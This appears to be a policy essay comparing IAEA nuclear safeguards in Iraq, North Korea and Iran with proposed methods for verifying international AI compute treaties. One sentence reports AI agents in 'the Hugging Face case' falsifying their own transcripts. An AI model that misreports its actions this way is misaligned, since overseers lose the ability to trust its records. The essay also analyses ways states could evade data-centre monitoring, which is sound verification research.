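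material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero for whole items such as fuel assemblies. Plants that handle powders and liquids will nearly always have a difference, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 80 kg in a period, the standard deviation is 0.8 kg, and a loss of 8 kg (one "significant quantity" of plutonium) would be obvious. If it handles 800 kg, the standard deviation is 8 kg. Inspectors who investigate only differences of more than two standard deviations, or 16 kg, would then notice the loss of one significant quantity about 16% of the time.

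Inspectors at a large plant therefore have to supplement accounting with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras, which record what happened between visits. These let inspectors rely on earlier measurements, which the agency calls maintaining "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is broken, inspectors know which container to measure again, though the break doesn't prove that anything is missing.

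At fuel fabrication plants, operators regularly send operating data to an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, so that a state can't show them the same material twice.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A particle's composition can reveal undeclared work.

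If someone takes plutonium without changing the accounts, the site will hold less than the accounts record. If they falsify the accounts, the accounts will disagree with the inspectors' own measurements. But most of the inspectors' methods protect only material and buildings that they know about.

### Iraq: correct about a quarter of the site

Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes what can happen outside those buildings. He had been a senior official in the agency's safeguards department and led one of the 1991 missions, but he is open about how little the agency had known.

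Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities, and gave the IAEA much stronger powers to inspect them. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), on 27 April Iraq declared only material it had already declared under safeguards.

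A team of 35 arrived in May. One group looked for the declared fuel and soon found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved the highly enriched uranium out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they showed the inspectors where. The other group searched the rest of Tuwaitha and found stripped buildings, signs of burned records, and debris scattered to cover traces of earlier work. Iraq said it made electrical transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the site's electricity supply was too large to fit that explanation.

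Intelligence from other governments then helped explain what the team had seen. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left. Experts who had worked on the American bomb programme in the 1940s studied pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for a method of enriching uranium that the United States had long since abandoned.

The next team traced the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then it was gone. The team then located it at a different camp and arrived without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Others drove after the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

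On 7 July, Iraq admitted working on three methods of enrichment. Its declarations that month also revealed six grams of secretly produced plutonium and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, or about 40 significant quantities. In September, inspectors in Baghdad seized documents describing work on a bomb. Iraq had made major progress but still had significant hurdles to overcome before it could have one, according to a January 2003 document reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

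Thorne's list of sites links Tuwaitha to both enrichment and weapons work, so part of the secret programme was at a place that inspectors visited twice a year. Their findings about the declared fuel seem to have been right, but checking every gram of it would not have revealed the secret programme. To find that, inspectors needed Iraq's defeat in a war, the authority of the Security Council and other countries' intelligence, and an AI inspector cannot count on any of these.

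### North Korea: samples that didn't fit the story

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how samples of declared material in North Korea pointed to something undeclared. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared some plutonium and the associated waste, and said both came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspections began in May, and by July the agency had noticed that the plutonium didn't match the stated history of the fuel. The plutonium also didn't match the waste.

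A reactor produces several isotopes of plutonium (atoms of the same element with different masses), in proportions that depend on how long the fuel stays inside. Inspectors can also estimate when plutonium was reprocessed, because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years, or nearly 5% a year. If reprocessing removed the americium, the amount that has built up since then shows roughly how long ago that happened. A state would find it much harder to change the atoms in both the product and the waste so that they agree than to rewrite an operating log.

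Mismatches like this can be innocent. The IAEA said that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation normally resolves them. In North Korea, it resolved some of the smaller discrepancies but not the major ones. North Korea said one of them arose because its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

The agency wanted to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another level below ground. North Korea refused to let them return or take samples, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that its doubts had come from its own samples and North Korea's statements.

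In January 1993, the agency told North Korea that it couldn't rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". A few grams might come from a laboratory experiment, but 8 kg could make a bomb. The analysis was good evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but the inspectors couldn't learn how wrong without access that North Korea could refuse. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the agency's board found that North Korea had breached its agreement and that the agency couldn't verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

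Inspectors needed only a few months to find a discrepancy in North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration, but it was still unresolved thirty years later. The IAEA still couldn't verify the declaration in 2002, when North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras. According to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, inspectors had had no access to any location in the country since April 2009.

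### What changed in 1997

In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks on whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers. The others needed states' consent and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, certain waste, and exports of specialised equipment and materials. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to more locations, where they can take environmental samples. The agency's board must still approve any sampling across a wide area.

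Complementary access worked in Iran, where the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that the locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had tried to clean the locations, but some traces remained after more than fifteen years.

If a state has accepted the protocol, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Otherwise, its conclusion covers only declared material. According to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force during 2024, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion. For 61 others, the conclusion covered only declared material because the agency was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

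The agency separates the two questions because their answers can differ. In 1990, it could have reported that Iraq's declared fuel was where it should be, and a reader could easily have wrongly concluded that Iraq had no weapons programme.

The IAEA's broader conclusion is worded positively, but it depends on finding no sign of diversion, undeclared production or undeclared material. An accountant might give only limited assurance on that kind of evidence. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance, so how reliable the conclusion is depends on how thoroughly the agency looked.

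Even a firm finding about declared material goes out of date. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the affected sites, according to AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA couldn't say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Its last estimate, from a year earlier, included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which would be a little over ten significant quantities. Iran could convert uranium in that form into bomb parts within one to three weeks if it had everything else ready.

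### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty is plausibly similar to verifying nuclear arms control, because both involve restricting companies as well as governments, protecting sensitive information, dealing with well-resourced adversaries, and checking a whole country's stock of things that also have peaceful uses. However, nuclear safeguards also depend on several facts about nuclear material that may not be true of AI.

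Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb maker in ten years as it is now, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. If the computing power needed halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well under the limit. The treaty's administrators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each change could require another negotiation.

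Nuclear accounting works because taking plutonium from a store reduces the amount left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted models afterwards would find nothing missing. Chip time is easier to account for, since a chip has only so much capacity in an hour. But while an inspector can detect a loss of plutonium months later by weighing the stock, nobody can measure what a chip did months ago, so the inspector has to rely on records from the time.

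The operator usually controls those records. An AI developer can alter its logs, and in the Hugging Face case, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own transcripts. North Korea couldn't control which isotopes the laboratories would find, whatever it wrote in its declaration. The closest equivalent for AI inspectors is probably a record kept by someone else, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings. Inspectors can use such records to challenge a developer's account without its cooperation, though they are a much cruder test than isotope ratios.

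*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related objection. Arms-control verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Methods for interpreting a model's internals aren't yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

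This is a strong objection to inspecting what a model can do, but a weaker one to inspecting hardware. Chips and power supplies are physical objects that inspectors can count. A chip is an item, like a fuel assembly, so the number unaccounted for should be zero. Inspectors could seal racks of unused chips and film the doors. They could also ask whether a building's electricity supply fits its declared purpose, as nuclear inspectors did at Tarmiya. Many nuclear safeguards methods could therefore be used to verify a treaty that limited the number of chips at a site, but counting chips wouldn't show whether a site was complying with limits on what models can do.

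Periodic inspections could also miss short AI training runs. The IAEA can space out its visits because turning nuclear material into bomb parts takes days to months. Training a leading model from scratch may take long enough for inspectors to catch it in progress, but further training of an existing model can be much quicker. If a prohibited run lasts two days and inspectors visit once a month at random, they have about a 7% chance of being there during the run. Inspectors would need to have, and trust, equipment that records continuously, which the IAEA already uses at some reactors.

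Protecting secrets may also be harder in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. An inspector can weigh a container of plutonium without learning how to build a bomb. For short-notice visits to centrifuge enrichment plants, the IAEA has agreed to terms that protect the technology. Counting chips should be no more intrusive, but checking a claim about how a company trained a model may mean reading its code.

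The comparison between nuclear and AI inspections is perhaps weakest on which states must accept them. The NPT requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states it recognises, including the United States and China, instead make "voluntary offers", under which the IAEA chooses facilities from a list drawn up by the state. Most of the leading AI developers are also based in those two countries. An AI agreement modelled on comprehensive safeguards would require both to accept a kind of inspection that neither has accepted for its own nuclear weapons programme.

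Treaties between rivals, such as the American-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, may be a closer model, though their inspectors also checked physical objects. Baker thinks states will probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them in 2023. He thinks this reluctance might fade as the risks become more pressing.

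## Inspecting data centres, chip plants and developers under an international agreement

No international agreement gives inspectors access to AI data centres, chip plants or developers' offices. Such inspections exist only as designs, and researchers have yet to build much of the equipment inspectors would need. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither has enforcement or verification mechanisms.

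The two presidents were due to discuss the incident channel again at a summit on 18 and 19 November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an event on 23 November, still describes only a dialogue and an emergency channel. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect the two countries to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. They point out that the leading AI companies don't yet provide the information that even an incident channel would need.

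Many of the designs assume a limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations. It would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. (Researchers often use this Nvidia chip as a unit of computing power.)

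### Four checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verifying a treaty like this into four checks:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has hidden data centres large enough for a violation.

A state that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and it will probably choose the one least likely to catch it. The overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their overall chance would be about 30%. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on sites already under control than on finding hidden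 ones.

### On the data-centre floor

If a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, an inspector can count the servers and open a random sample to check that each holds eight chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which the inspector could compare with the declared inventory. If the manufacturer's sales records were also available, the inspector could look for chips that should be somewhere else.

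The cabling shows which servers can exchange data quickly, which matters if the treaty limits how many chips may work together. The electricity supply gives a rough check on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, so if a state declares that many and the building draws 15 MW, it may contain undeclared chips or just have inefficient cooling.

The number of chips also limits how much computing the site could have done. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, 10,000 of them do about 10^25 operations in 30 days. They would need about eight years to reach the loosest proposed limit, 10^27, so counting the chips would almost be enough to verify compliance at this site. But several sites could share a training run, and twenty like this one would need only five months. Under the strictest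 limit, 10^24, this site alone could violate the treaty in three days. An inspector who arrived the following week could not tell from the chips and cables whether they had been used for that training run or only to answer customers' questions.

Wasil and colleagues mention that data centres could deceive inspectors by hiding hardware or altering logs. Since the host has to agree to a visit, it may have time to hide things. A treaty could reduce that problem by allowing permanent on-site inspectors or "challenge inspections" at short notice, as the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban does. Neither would make the logs reliable if the host could alter them between visits.

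### Finding out what the chips computed

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments to prevent later changes to the records. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data, such as a log entry. It doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can repeat the calculation and check whether the strings match. If an operator had to hand over commitments every day, it couldn't rewrite an old entry undetected after learning that an inspector wanted to see it.

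The operator could still write a false entry when first recording the work. An inspector can test for this by choosing entries at random, rerunning the declared code on the declared data on a trusted computer, and comparing the results. If 1% of the entries misdescribe the work, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 3%.

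| Share of the logged work that is misdescribed | 300 entries repeated | 3,000 entries | 30,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| None, because the violation took place on undeclared chips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The larger the site, the more log entries an inspector needs to repeat to have the same chance of detecting a violation of a given size. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. One per cent of that is 72,000 chip-hours, or about 10^23 operations, which is the draft treaty's limit on further training. If each log entry covers ten chip-hours, a trusted cluster of 100 chips could repeat a sample of 300 entries in 30 hours, giving the inspector about a 95% chance of detecting a violation that made up 1% of the month's work. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same violation would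 be only 0.1% of the work, so the inspector would need to repeat about 3,000 entries for the same chance.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every false entry. AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so the inspector has to allow for small differences. If rerunning the computations exposes only half of the false entries in the sample, the 95% falls to 78%. If 1% of honest entries also fail to match, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass this kind of test as an unsolved problem.

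An operator might try to avoid detection by splitting a prohibited training run into small jobs. Harack and colleagues think random checks of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt. If the run consists of 1,000 jobs and an inspector examines a random 1% of all jobs, the chance of examining at least one from the run is over 99.99%. The inspector would still have to recognise that the job was part of a larger run.

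Repeating entries tests whether the log is accurate, but it can't detect work that the operator left out. Compute accounting checks for omissions by comparing the amount of computing power the logged work needed with the amount the chips used. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the amount used with sensors such as power meters. If that estimate is accurate to within 5%, up to 500 of the 10,000 chips could have been doing undeclared work, and 500 chips can do 10^24 operations in about two months. The amount needed is also uncertain because some programs use chips less efficiently than others, so an operator could blame a discrepancy on a badly written program.

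Work on these measurements was still under way in November 2026, when *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) discussed checking declared work against the electric current that chips draw. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include periods of training hidden inside work declared as serving users, so researchers have at least begun to study deliberate concealment as well as ordinary use.

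Inspectors could also use network taps to copy the data that chips send one another, then check whether this traffic fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later verification in a way both sides could trust. The proposal doesn't cover whether the declared work complies with the rules, so inspectors would need a separate test for that.

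With hardware attestation, chips would sign statements about which code, data and model they had used. This relies on secure boot, a feature meant to let a chip run only approved system software. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, since inspectors wouldn't have to infer the computation from outside measurements. But the record is complete only if the operator can't delete statements or switch the feature off unnoticed, so inspectors would probably still have to check random chips for tampering.

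Attestation had practical limits too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports, citing an earlier paper, that existing confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, did not support work spread over several AI chips. Leading training runs use hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would add this support, so newer chips may not have the same limit. Security flaws could be harder to fix. The draft treaty comes with a warning that current technology probably has vulnerabilities that would let chip owners bypass monitoring. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing.

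### At a chip plant

An inspector at a chip plant would mainly compare its output with its declared sales. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the maximum output from the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. The number of working chips also depends on the yield, the share that pass the plant's tests.

Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips. At a yield of 70%, it makes 420,000 working chips. If it reported a yield of 65%, it would declare only 390,000 and could sell the other 30,000 undeclared each month, enough to fill three data centres the size of the one in the earlier example. Inspectors who only counted machines and wafers wouldn't notice. They would also have to watch the tests or count the rejected chips.

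Inspectors could also compare a chip plant's figures with those of other suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging used in leading AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a plant under-reported its output, the memory makers' sales might be too high for the declared number of chips. To hide the mismatch, the plant would need help from another company, probably in another country.

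Wasil and colleagues note that a state might conceal an entire plant, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. This makes chip production much easier to monitor than chip use. Chips can still go missing after they leave the plant, and the fewer chips a violation requires, the easier it is to divert enough of them.

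If the treaty requires chips to have monitoring features, inspectors can check for them by sampling chips partway through production. It would be much harder to show that the chips contained nothing else. Harack and colleagues say that the techniques that might reveal a finished advanced chip's entire structure would destroy the chip. A state might therefore accept a rival's figures for how many chips a plant had made but refuse to rely on the monitoring features inside them.

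### At a developer's offices

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visiting a developer review its code and training records, check that it carried out the required tests and safeguards, and interview key staff about security concerns. These sources are most useful together. If a plan shows a training run of 10^25 operations in March, the logs from our 10,000-chip data centre should show about a month of matching work, and the engineers should be able to explain what it was for.

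Inspectors are probably easier to mislead at AI developers than at data centres or chip plants. Wasil and colleagues point out that developers can change or hide software quickly, and that a state could develop AI at an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think that interviews could reveal violations through inconsistencies between people's accounts, but say it is unclear how well either method would work. That depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. A small, committed team might keep a violation secret for years.

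Some treaties might restrict research as well as large training runs. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), covert AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. It recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, intelligence work that starts with the people most likely to take part, and sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project. Sting operations could help a government enforce the rules at home, but they would do little to stop a project the government itself was running.

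### Looking for undeclared chips

Sales records give a first estimate of how many chips inspectors might be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

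They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very high, since a million chips could fill 100 data centres like the one in our example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for just 15% of the chips.

Satellite images can help locate the rest. Analysts look mainly at cooling equipment, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A building of about 2,000 square metres could hold 10,000 H100s, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary buildings.

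The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with the time each site would need to reach the draft treaty's limit, assuming the same working speed as before.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Sites with similar power use | Time to do 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more | 3 days |
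| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use more | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial electricity customers | 289 days |

The claim that satellites can find data centres as small as about 10 MW comes from one study, whose classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, they don't think inspectors can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

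*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s in an underwater data centre is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still to set up. An ordinary industrial building is therefore the most likely hiding place and one of the least conspicuous, though it may be easier to detect once it is running than a data centre on the seabed.

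Electricity records can reveal a site that uses a lot of power day and night, but some factories, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also fit that pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A constant load of 10 MW is therefore a good reason to visit a building but weak evidence of a violation. Wasil and colleagues describe energy monitoring as plausible in theory but unproven in practice. They add that a state could place a data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be harder to notice.

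Informants can tell inspectors what satellites can't, such as what a building is for. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. In 2016, the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. An employee at a secret government data centre would take a much greater risk and might have no way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular in-person interviews, but inspectors can interview only people they already know about. Small sites also have fewer employees who could talk.

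If satellite analysts had a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, informants 30% and electricity records 20%, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one method would find it would be 72%. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because a small site in an ordinary building is hard to find by any of these methods.

Success also depends heavily on the treaty's compute limit. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 operations in a month but would need about 80 years to reach 10^27. With a limit of 10^27, inspectors could concentrate on sites of 100,000 chips or more, which are much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if better training methods forced the limit down, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of the system to fail.

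They also say the search would be easier if inspectors tracked every new chip from the plant to a monitored data centre, because they would then need to look for hidden chips only when the treaty begins. The hidden stock couldn't grow after that, and older chips would gradually wear out or become less useful. The longer states wait, the more untracked chips there will be at the start.

### Secrecy and managed access

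The transparency-security trade-off also affects international inspections, because even a list of locations can be sensitive. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces may not want anyone to know where all their chips are. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that a data centre's location is less useful to a competitor than the models inside it.

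A state may obstruct inspectors even if it hasn't broken the rule they came to check. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the organisation protecting his regime. AI inspectors would sometimes be wrong if they treated every refusal as proof of a violation, but accepting every security excuse would give violators an easy way to avoid inspection.

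Under managed access, a compromise used in arms control, the host may hide sensitive details as long as inspectors can still answer their question. At a data centre, for example, inspectors might count chips, read power meters and take sealed copies of logs without seeing any screens. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to establish that no unauthorised training is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. The draft treaty allows less invasive monitoring at sensitive sites, although according to its commentary other parties might consider this unfair. A state might also prefer to break the rules at the sites with the least monitoring.

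Harack and colleagues propose to replace much of the inspector's work with a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect. The state under inspection would first hand over commitments to its code, data and results. It would then send the encrypted material to the centre, where a program would confirm that it matched the commitments. The other side would supply secret tests for the centre to run on the material. Both sides would see only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. Harack (2026) suggests in *AI Verification* that tools like this could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

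A pass-or-fail result leaks very little, but it also gives an inspector little information. An automated test checks only what its designers thought to check, so it wouldn't pick up an unexpected clue like the oversized electricity supply at Tarmiya. States would probably want human inspectors to be able to follow up an odd result, and would have to agree in advance how much more the host must then reveal.

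Both sides would also have to trust the equipment in the neutral centre. Since nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, one side might suspect that the other had tampered with a chip. Harack and colleagues think that states could avoid part of this problem by using older, simpler chips for the monitoring devices, which the two sides could manufacture together. The powerful AI chips that run the tests would still be hard to verify.

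Baker and colleagues also worry that monitoring equipment could give someone too much power. Some proposals would let a verification body disable chips remotely if their owner broke the rules. That could stop a violation quickly, but a government that gained control of the system could use it against a rival or its own citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

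### How soon inspectors could be confident

Harack and colleagues, the most optimistic, conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to become common.

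Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible response to every technical problem they identified, but expect states to be able to get round both the chips' built-in features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal methods aren't yet feasible, but think more physical access can often make up for this. A state willing to let inspectors stay in its data centres might therefore not have to wait for better chips.

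These opinions are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had worked separately. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Harack and Baker reports, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Harack report as well as his own. Brundage also led the proposal that described AAL-4 audits as infeasible in January 2026.

The researchers seem to disagree partly because they ask different questions. Harack and colleagues are confident mainly about verifying what happens in data centres that inspectors can equip and monitor. They rely on satellites and intelligence to limit what happens elsewhere. They also assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. If so, inspectors will need to find small data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten think they can't do reliably.

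With enough money and access, inspectors could plausibly have high confidence in the declared sites within a few years. They are much less likely to soon have the same confidence that no undeclared sites exist, unless the treaty sets a high limit on computing or states begin tracking chips well before it takes effect.

If inspectors can't monitor a declared site well enough, it could be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten include this as a last resort in the system they describe, and inspectors would keep verifying that the hardware stays off. Checking that 10,000 chips are drawing no power is far easier than checking what they are computing, and it reveals no secrets. But the owner would lose the use of equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so states would probably agree to a shutdown only if they were very worried about what the chips might otherwise do.
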